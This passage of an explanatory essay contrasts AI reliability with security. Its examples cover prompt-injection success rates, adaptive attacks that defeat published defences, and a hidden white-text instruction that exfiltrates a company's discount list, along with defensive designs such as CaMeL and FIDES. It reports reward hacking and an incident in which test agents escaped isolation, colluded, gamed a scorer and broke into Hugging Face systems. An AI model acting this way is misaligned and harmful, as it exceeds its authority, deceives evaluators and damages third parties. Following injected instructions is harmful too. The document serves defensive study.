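If every collapse came from flipping a single critical bit, the model would have about 180 critical bits. With 180 such bits, each flipped with a probability of 0.0003, the chance of flipping at least one is about 5.3%. One random flip would then have roughly a one in four million chance of breaking the model, while an attacker who knew where the critical bits were would need to flip only one. These figures are only an illustration, because large models may have a different share of critical bits.

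An attacker may be able to find which bits to flip without access to the target model. Many models that process both pictures and text contain a publicly available language model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) selected bits in the public language models and then flipped the same bits in the picture-and-text models built on them, without searching again. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations the paper evaluated. The damage also varied with how the bit was selected, so an experiment with one selection method may understate the damage a better-informed attacker could do.

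### What a benchmark average leaves out

Flipping bits requires access to the hardware, but anyone who can email a language model can change its input. A language model reads pieces of words, which nobody can alter by a tenth of a level, so the √d formula does not apply directly. Testers can still compare how the model performs on ordinary inputs and on chosen ones.

An average-case benchmark draws inputs *x* from some distribution *D* and estimates

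average-case failure rate = average over *x* of F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 if it succeeds. As with the pump's test infusions, *D* should match the operational profile. Testing more inputs makes it more precise.

An attack evaluation starts with a set of tasks *t* and a set *A* of things the attacker may do. It looks for the worst outcome on each task:

attack success rate = average over *t* of the maximum of F(t, a) over all *a* in *A*.

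Nobody can try every possible text, so testers report the worst outcome they found. Apart from chance in which tasks were selected, this result can only underestimate the true worst case. A measured rate of zero might mean that no attack exists or that the testers were not good enough to find one.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise referral letters and book appointments. Its benchmark consists of 10,000 ordinary letters, none of which contains a prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to send the patient's records elsewhere. The model would get the same score whether it always followed such instructions or never did.

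### One try and many

Some developers now publish prompt-injection success rates at more than one number of tries. The table gives these rates for four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, alongside the rate expected if every try had the same, independent chance of success. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, from tests in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark and appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

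| Model | Success at one try | Number of tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows allow a fair comparison between models. In every row, retrying helps the attacker a great deal but less than the formula for independent tries predicts.

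The likely reason is that the cases differ in difficulty, as with the hospital pumps, only some of which still had the factory password. The measurements for Opus 4.5 fit a simple model in which 37% of cases always resist and each try succeeds 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. This gives success rates of 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. If this model is right, a hundred more tries of the same kind would gain the attacker almost nothing, though a new kind of attack might still succeed in the resistant cases. Opus 5 has only two measurements, too few to tell whether the rate levels off soon after 15 tries or keeps rising.

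As with the pumps, it also matters whether the attacker needs one particular target. The 2.0% applies to an attacker who sends 15 letters to one hospital. An attacker who sends one letter to each of 1,000 hospitals has a 0.2% chance of success at each, and can expect two successes.

The result also depends heavily on where the attacker can place the text. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, whereas in the graphical interface 57.1% succeeded by the 200th attempt even with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Testers wrote those scenarios, so they are not a random sample of the attacks that real attackers will write. Even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to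 2.3%, by the rule of three.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three published attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, about 0.05% of attacks succeeded when the user tried to override the model's instructions directly, and 3.77% when the attack was in material the model read through a tool. In the newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, ten times as often as against Opus 5. All three figures may be right, but a buyer who saw only the first would get a poor idea of how the model handles hostile email.

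Resistance to prompt injection is improving quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Lower rates of successful attacks are good evidence of progress against the tested attacks, but weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the new model first.

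### Defences that had looked perfect

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that preparation matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests had usually used a static set of old attack texts or a general-purpose attack program with little computing time.

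The team instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attackers knew the defence and adjusted their methods to it. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best, either one of three types of automated search or human testing. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations, while others used only its answers. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. The researchers also checked successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring program.

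The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on its user's request when it reads untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. Human testers produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The team saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt-based defences like these.

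This is strong evidence that static tests can be badly misleading. The results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure and the procedures differed. They also did not try to measure how much work it takes to break a defence. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken with a fixed amount of ordinary computing, such as a day on a cluster of GPUs. That is a sensible standard for a defence that claims to stop any attacker, but a hospital worried about amateurs might still want one that takes a day's computing to break. The study does not show which of the 12 defences would take that much.

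Evaluating defences this way is expensive because the best attackers are still people. Anthropic writes that human security researchers are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs had long found attacks far more reliably than people could. A developer who tests a language model only with automated attacks may therefore greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed.

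### When a broken defence is still useful

A defence that fails against attackers may still prevent accidents. Qi and colleagues make this argument about the training and filters that developers use to stop language models from producing harmful text. They argue that these measures reduce accidental harm even though people can get past them with jailbreaks, which critics sometimes take as evidence that the measures do not work at all. They also argue that testers should judge the measures separately for ordinary users and for attackers.

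Suppose an assistant accidentally gives 100 harmful answers in a million ordinary conversations, and a filter catches 80 of them. The filter still catches those 80 even if anyone who studies it for an afternoon can bypass it. Removing it for that reason would let the 80 harmful answers through without stopping any attacker.

Qi and colleagues draw on earlier work with image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created tests for everyday disturbances of pictures rather than the worst possible changes. They found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a classifier substantially more robust to common disturbances. For the braking car, such a defence might reduce how often the car wrongly detects a lorry in bad weather but do nothing about the projected image.

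This supports the general point, but a result for pictures does not show how much a particular filter helps a language model. Developers can measure that by running the model on ordinary conversations with and without the filter. They may then wrongly present the result as protection against attackers, or a customer may read it that way, but an 80% reduction in accidents does not show how many attacks the filter will stop.

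### What a test report has to state

A report can prevent this confusion by identifying the claim the test supports and giving the conditions. The same four items matter for accidents and attacks, but they require different information in each case.

| Item | For a claim about accidents | For a claim about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | The mix of inputs and how closely it matches ordinary use | The tasks, and where the attacker could put text, such as emails or web pages |
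| Attacker's knowledge | None, since nobody is aiming at the system | Whether attackers saw only the model's answers or also knew its weights and defences |
| Number of tries | How many inputs the testers used and how many failed | Success at one try and at many against the same target |
| Adaptation | Whether developers had already tuned the model on the test inputs | Whether attackers designed their attacks for this defence, and how much time they had |

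Developers differ in how much they publish about prompt injection tests. In a comparison of documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on one kind of task, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Even a full report depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers can reduce the problem by using tasks that closely resemble real work.

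For the hospital, a useful claim about accidents would be that the model misread 3 of 10,000 ordinary referral letters drawn at random from last year's post. A useful claim about attacks would be that testers who knew the model's defences made it disclose records in 4% of tasks, given a week to prepare and 100 tries per task. Neither figure can replace the other. The second also doesn't measure how many records the model could disclose, which depends on what the hospital lets it access.

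## Designing the system around an AI component

The damage a model can do depends on the programs around it. At a hypothetical company that makes infusion pumps, an AI assistant can read the sales office's email, search the company's files and send messages. Anna, a saleswoman, asks it to tell a customer when some spare parts will arrive. The assistant reads the customer's email, finds the order in the files and sends a reply. A model that uses tools in this way is often called an agent.

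### Designing for accidents

Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 replies a week and everyone who writes to it is honest. The search fails 2% of the time because the file server is busy, so the assistant starts the task again, up to three tries in all. If the failures are independent, one task in 125,000 fails all three times.

The model also misreads something, such as an order number, in 4% of replies. The company therefore runs it three times on each email and uses an answer only if at least two runs agree. This reduces the error rate to less than 0.5% if errors in the three runs are independent.

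If no two runs agree, or if the model's reported confidence that it has found the right order is below 90%, the assistant's fallback is to send nothing and put the email in Anna's queue. Anna also reads 100 randomly selected sent replies each week, which will give her a good estimate of the error rate after a few months.

### One hostile email

Suppose a competitor posing as a customer sends one of the 2,000 emails. The competitor writes an ordinary question about spare parts and, below it, adds an instruction in white text on a white background for the assistant to find the list of customers' discounts and send it to the competitor. The model follows such an instruction 2% of the time.

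Retrying helps the competitor. If the email also asks a question that makes the search fail, the assistant retries and reads the hidden text up to three times, which raises the chance that it obeys at least once to 5.9%.

A majority vote over several runs makes the likelier outcome even more likely, so it can help either the defender or the attacker. If each run independently has a 2% chance of obeying a competitor's instruction, the chance that at least two of three runs obey is 0.12%. But a competitor who can practise on the same model may find a wording that works 90% of the time, and voting then raises the chance of success to 97%.

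The confidence threshold does little to stop this attack. The model's confidence that it has found the right file may be high, because the discount list is the file requested in the hidden text. The attacker can also include an instruction in the email to report 99% confidence.

Anna's weekly sample has a 5% chance of including the message that leaked the list, and she would read it only after the leak. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often something happens, but a single leak is enough for the competitor.

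The fallback holds up best because Anna may notice that something is odd. But she could also be fooled, and someone who wants to disrupt the office could fill her queue with 5,000 confusing emails.

All five measures affect how often the assistant goes wrong or how soon somebody finds out, but none limits what it can do when it goes wrong.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an older program with a similar weakness. In the 1970s Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code. Customers could name a file where the compiler would put debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in the directory that held the billing records, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his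 debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

A confused deputy is a component that has its own authority and misuses it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler the extra permission. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and might hold more in future. Tymshare first let programs state which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

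Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging information. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

The email assistant has Anna's permission to search files and send messages. The competitor has neither permission but can write text that the assistant reads. Tymshare's programmers could find the places where the compiler wrote to a file and decide whose authority each write should use. A language model receives Anna's request and the competitor's email as a single text, and nobody can identify a specific line of code where it confuses the two.

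### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

Many security specialists compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a database attack known for nearly 30 years. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

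In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He explains that a language model only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions or mark which parts of the text are data, but both methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. People who expect a complete fix may build systems that depend on one.

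He advises companies to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. Companies should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

He also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant then couldn't open the discount list while handling the competitor's email, because the competitor isn't allowed to see it. It could still look up an honest customer's delivery date if the company lets customers see their own orders.

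The argument about tokens is a convincing explanation of why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a hidden instruction, but we can't infer from it how often a well-trained model will obey one.

### Could training be enough?

One argument that training could solve the problem is that human clerks have no firm border between data and instructions either. They read their manager's notes and strangers' letters in the same way, but they seldom send the price list to whoever asks for it. According to mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed that prompt injection could be fixed, but the post does not name them or give their reasons.

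The best evidence for this view is the fall in attack success rates, which reached 0.2% for a single attempt against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2026. At that rate, a company that received ten hostile emails a day would still see about seven attacks succeed each year. It might accept seven unwanted calendar entries, but not seven leaked discount lists.

There is also evidence against relying on training. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Nasr's team that attackers could get past a combination of two methods for training models to put trusted instructions ahead of other text 100% of the time. Newer models may do better.

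A defence outside the model does not depend on the model resisting prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that restricts an agent's tool calls. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time at first and 2.6% when the attackers adapted to the defence. The test was very small, and the paper describes its results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. For now, training is a good way to reduce successful injections, but a company should not rely on a trained model alone to protect its files from instructions in a stranger's email.

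### Taking away one of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test. An agent can have three powers:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three powers in one session. If it needs all three, a person has to supervise it, or its actions have to pass some other reliable check.

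Anna's assistant has all three. The company could remove A by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, but new customers would get no answer. It could remove B by blocking access to the files, but the assistant could not find any delivery dates. The remaining option is to restrict C, either by having the assistant write drafts for Anna to approve or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients.

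With 2,000 replies a week, Anna would have to approve 400 drafts a day, or one every 72 seconds for eight hours. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has made the model encode in invisible characters. Letting the assistant send only to colleagues is not entirely safe either, because a hostile email could make it ask one of them to approve a payment or ignore an alert.

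Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. The rule's main advantage is that a manager who knows nothing about language models can check whether a system follows it.

### Permissions for one task

The company can also make each permission narrower. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose that permissions last for one task instead of a whole session. They also argue that text from a document should not have the same authority as the user to choose a destination or widen access. In their system, a language model proposes short-lived permissions,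 and an ordinary program checks them before any action takes effect.

For Anna's request, the assistant might receive permission to read one customer's orders and send that customer one message. This also limits accidents, since a model that picks the wrong customer cannot open that customer's file.

But *AgentCap* (2026) points out that narrow permissions are not enough if an attacker can change the details of a legitimate action. If the hidden text can put the discount list into the reply Anna asked for, the competitor does not need a second message.

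*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools offer a preview, ask for confirmation and let users undo an action. A user can restore a deleted calendar entry, but the company cannot take back a list that the competitor has already read.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part. The table applies them to the email assistant.

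| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What the hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model decides on all its actions before it reads any email | Change the wording of the reply, or other details of the planned actions |
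| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and returns only a yes or no, for example | Make that model give the wrong answer about this one email |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the email, while another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the email | Change the wording of the reply |
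| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Not applicable, since this pattern deals with hostile text in the request |

A company that uses the patterns can keep all three of the powers in Meta's rule. An assistant with a fixed plan can read a stranger's email, search the files and send a reply, but the stranger cannot add a step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. However, a programmer has to build the patterns into the software, while a company can sometimes meet Meta's rule by turning off a tool.

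"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to be made reliably safe with current language models. It recommends building agents for specific jobs and combining several design patterns. This is good advice for a sales office, but less helpful to a company that bought its assistant to do many kinds of work.

### CaMeL and FIDES

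Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first designs of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request before receiving any other data. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which includes a mathematical model of CaMeL, explains that each value carries tags recording where it came from. A recipient's address taken from an email stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it, so ordinary code can refuse to send anything there.

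According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. The assistant could therefore summarise a to-do list but could not read the list and carry out the tasks on it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related design from Microsoft that allows some tasks of this kind. Its planner passes requests between the main model and the tools. A memory holds text that the main model should not see. A second model can read this text but cannot use tools. An ordinary program, called the policy engine, checks each action before it happens.

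Every piece of data has two labels. One shows whether it is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people who could read every part may read the result. Suppose Anna and the customer may read an email, while Anna and her manager Ben may read a file. A draft that uses both is then only for Anna:

{Anna, customer} ∩ {Anna, Ben} = {Anna}.

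Suppose Anna asks the assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben. One of the three is from the competitor.

1. Anna's request enters the conversation as trusted. The main model asks to read the emails, and the policy engine allows this.
2. The email tool returns three untrusted texts. The planner puts them in the memory and shows the main model only a name for them, such as "emails_0".
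3. The main model asks the second model to summarise emails_0. The second model may obey the competitor's hidden text, but it has no tools. The planner stores its answer as "summary_0", which is also untrusted.
4. The main model asks to send summary_0 to Ben. The policy engine checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from a trusted conversation. They did, so the message goes out.

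The competitor can spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but cannot choose another recipient or open another file.

If Anna instead asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar when a customer proposes one, the main model needs information from the email. It can read the whole text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy engine blocks consequential actions from then on. Or it can send the second model a question that the second model can answer only with yes or no. The competitor could still cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the main model to act on it.

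### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels in this way can enforce explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in a particular run. Explicit secrecy means that *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) have the same public part, so the calls never copy a secret to a public place.

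An outsider may still learn confidential information from which tool calls the assistant makes. If the assistant writes to a customer only when a confidential file lists the order as late, any message reveals that the order is listed as late. FIDES allows this because preventing it would mean banning almost every public action after the assistant has read anything secret.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user, the main model's setup and the tools are trustworthy. If somebody marks the competitor as a trusted sender, the policy engine will enforce the wrong labels even though it is working correctly.

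### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. The ordinary agent has one model that reads everything.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
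|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In tests with attacks, the ordinary agent carried out 152 malicious tasks without policy checks and none with them. FIDES also carried out none with the checks, but it carried out 21 without them because its main model could still read hostile text and act on it.

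Average task completion across the four settings falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some failures are intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks this because it cannot distinguish a legitimate file from a malicious one. Others occur because the main model mixes up which name stands for which text. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, made fewer of these mistakes and completed 68% of the travel tasks.

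Kolluri and colleagues, who built on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair because companies that worry about attacks make an unprotected agent ask a person before every consequential action. Under that rule, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own version, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia tells the main model the policies so that it can plan around them.

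Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, Anna can approve it once instead of approving each job. This saves time, but if the email contains a hidden eleventh job, she has approved that too.

### What still needs care

FIDES is less suited to Anna's original request, a reply to a customer. The second model has to read the customer's email and something from the company's files, and its text goes back to the sender. If the sender is the competitor, hidden text in the email might make the second model include anything it has been given. A policy that checks only who decided to send the message would allow this. A policy that also checks who may read the contents would block the leak, but also legitimate replies, unless the company has labelled each order as readable by the customer who placed it.

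The company can avoid most of this difficulty by having the second model extract only the order number from the email. Ordinary code would then check that the order belongs to the sender, look up the delivery date and insert it into a prepared reply. The model would process the hostile text without access to the discount list. The replies would be less graceful, and Anna would have to answer unusual questions herself.

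Neither CaMeL nor FIDES protects against a model's own bad judgement. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the model because they were untrusted. The model decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. No hostile text had influenced the decision, so the policy allowed the change.

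The company therefore still needs its measures against accidents, and some of them work better in the new design. For example, it can run the second model three times and take a vote on the order number. A hostile email might still change the result, but the attacker would control only a number, which ordinary code then checks.

### Errors and attacks in EU law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, also treats errors and attacks separately. An email assistant would usually not be high-risk, but it could become so if the company used it to sort job applications.

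Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, in particular those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Bauer Group's *Accuracy, Robustness, Cybersecurity*, a company guide to the Act, lists redundancy, backup systems and fail-safe mechanisms as suitable measures.

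Paragraph 5, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that measures should prevent data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. Poisoning means tampering with the data or components from which developers build a model, and an adversarial example is an input designed to make the model err. The paragraph does not name prompt injection, but a hostile email fits the description of an adversarial example reasonably well.

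A developer could satisfy much of paragraph 4 by running three copies of a model with a backup, but this would do very little to satisfy paragraph 5. The reference to third parties also might not cover a salesman who misuses his own access to the assistant.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, partly because two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were late with the technical standards it had requested to show developers how to comply.

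### Design questions

A team building an assistant like Anna's can ask each of the following questions twice, once about accidents and once about attacks.

| Question | Reliability answer | Security answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen when a step fails? | Try again | Limit the tries for each email, because each one gives an attacker another chance |
| What is the model's confidence good for? | Deciding which replies a person should check, once the team has compared it with past results | Nothing that grants permission, because hostile text can influence it |
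| Is it worth running several models? | Yes, if they make different mistakes | Only if the same hostile text is unlikely to mislead most of them |
| What should a person review? | A random sample, to estimate the error rate | Consequential actions that the policy cannot clear, before they happen |
| What may the assistant open? | Whatever its usual tasks require | Only what the current task requires |
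| Who decides on the next action? | The model, using everything it has read | The user's request, with ordinary code checking each action |
| Why record where data came from? | To trace a mistake to its source | To decide which actions the data may influence |
| What happens when the assistant cannot cope? | It passes the email to a person | It does the same, but with a limit per sender so that nobody can flood the queue |
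| What belongs in the log? | Errors and how often they occur | Refused and failed tool calls, which may be an attacker's first attempts |

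## Whether the adversary must be a person

People often describe security as protection against adversarial human action. That description clearly needs the word "adversarial", but it may not need "human". The hostile email came from a competitor, but the company's defences would work the same way if another firm's AI agent had written it, even if nobody at that firm had wanted the agent to.

### Two devils

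The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, described two kinds of opponent, named after religious ideas of evil. In a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, a scientist looking for order plays a game against disorganisation, and Wiener asks which kind of devil disorganisation is. A Manichaean devil wants to win, so it bluffs and changes its tactics when someone begins to understand them. An Augustinian devil is only the absence of order. Nature is the second kind, because it can be extremely hard to understand but does not change its laws to keep scientists confused.

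An error-correcting code that handles this year's radiation will also handle next year's, but attackers who learn about the code will look for a way to flip two bits in the same block.

A human enemy is not always Manichaean in practice. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be moments later. Sina Najafi, introducing an interview with the historian Peter Galison, notes that the device's success depended partly on what kind of pilot Wiener imagined. A pilot under fire means harm, but if he doesn't know how the device makes its predictions, engineers can treat his habits as a statistical problem, much like the wind.

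### Malice, intent and adaptation

Malice is neither necessary nor sufficient to make someone an adversary in the security sense. When a hospital hires a tester to break into its pumps, the tester means no harm, but the pumps still have to withstand the same tricks a criminal would use. An insurer can treat extortionists who try every internet address much like a random fault, even though they are malicious.

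An adversary does not need intentions. Bacteria have none, but if doctors rely on one antibiotic, strains that survive it spread, and the drug gradually stops working. Reliability estimates fail in such cases because selection keeps moving the inputs towards the defence's weak points.

Schneier describes the security engineer's opponent as intelligent and malicious, but also advises engineers to think like an alien. He quotes the science fiction editor John W. Campbell, who said an alien thinks as well as a human but not like one.

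The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues already lists "humans and other systems" as possible intruders, with malicious software as an example. It defines intruders as malicious entities that try to exceed their authority. A virus fits this definition because its author had malicious intent. An AI agent that breaks into a computer to finish a harmless task exceeds its authority but may not be malicious, in which case it meets only part of the definition. Avižienis and colleagues did expect surprises as systems became too complex to understand, and they mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

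### Search without malice

Suppose a developer asks a model for 1,000 attempts at a programming problem and keeps the one that an automated scorer rates highest. The scorer gives full marks to only 1 in 1,000 wrong attempts. If all 1,000 attempts are wrong and the scorer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets full marks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. When that happens, the developer keeps a wrong program and believes it is right, although nothing in the process was trying to fool the scorer.

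The risk of picking a wrong program depends on how often the model writes a correct one. If 1% of its attempts are correct, about ten correct programs and one wrong one will get full marks, so a program picked from among them will be wrong about 9% of the time. If the problem has no solution, every program with full marks is wrong.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common in later attempts, whereas picking the best of 1,000 attempts leaves the next 1,000 unchanged. Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 uses a shortcut that the scorer always wrongly passes, while genuine attempts pass 10% of the time. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of the shortcut rise tenfold per round. Its share of attempts grows from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50% and then 91%.

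If the developer repairs the scorer, the shortcut no longer scores well and the next most successful one spreads instead. This is much like defending against an attacker who tries something new after every patch. But training can reinforce only what some attempt has already done, whereas a person can read the scorer's code and go straight to the flaw. This difference is smaller for AI agents that can read code and explore their surroundings.

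### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a target program. It ran the agents in an environment meant to be isolated and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tasks.

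OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

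OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had decided that their tasks were impossible, so they were looking for a way to get a passing score from it anyway.

An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer appeared to be the main aim for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough. They are based on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show the real cause of their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the analysis, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. Still, both reports describe agents trying to get a passing score, and neither found any intent to harm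 Hugging Face.

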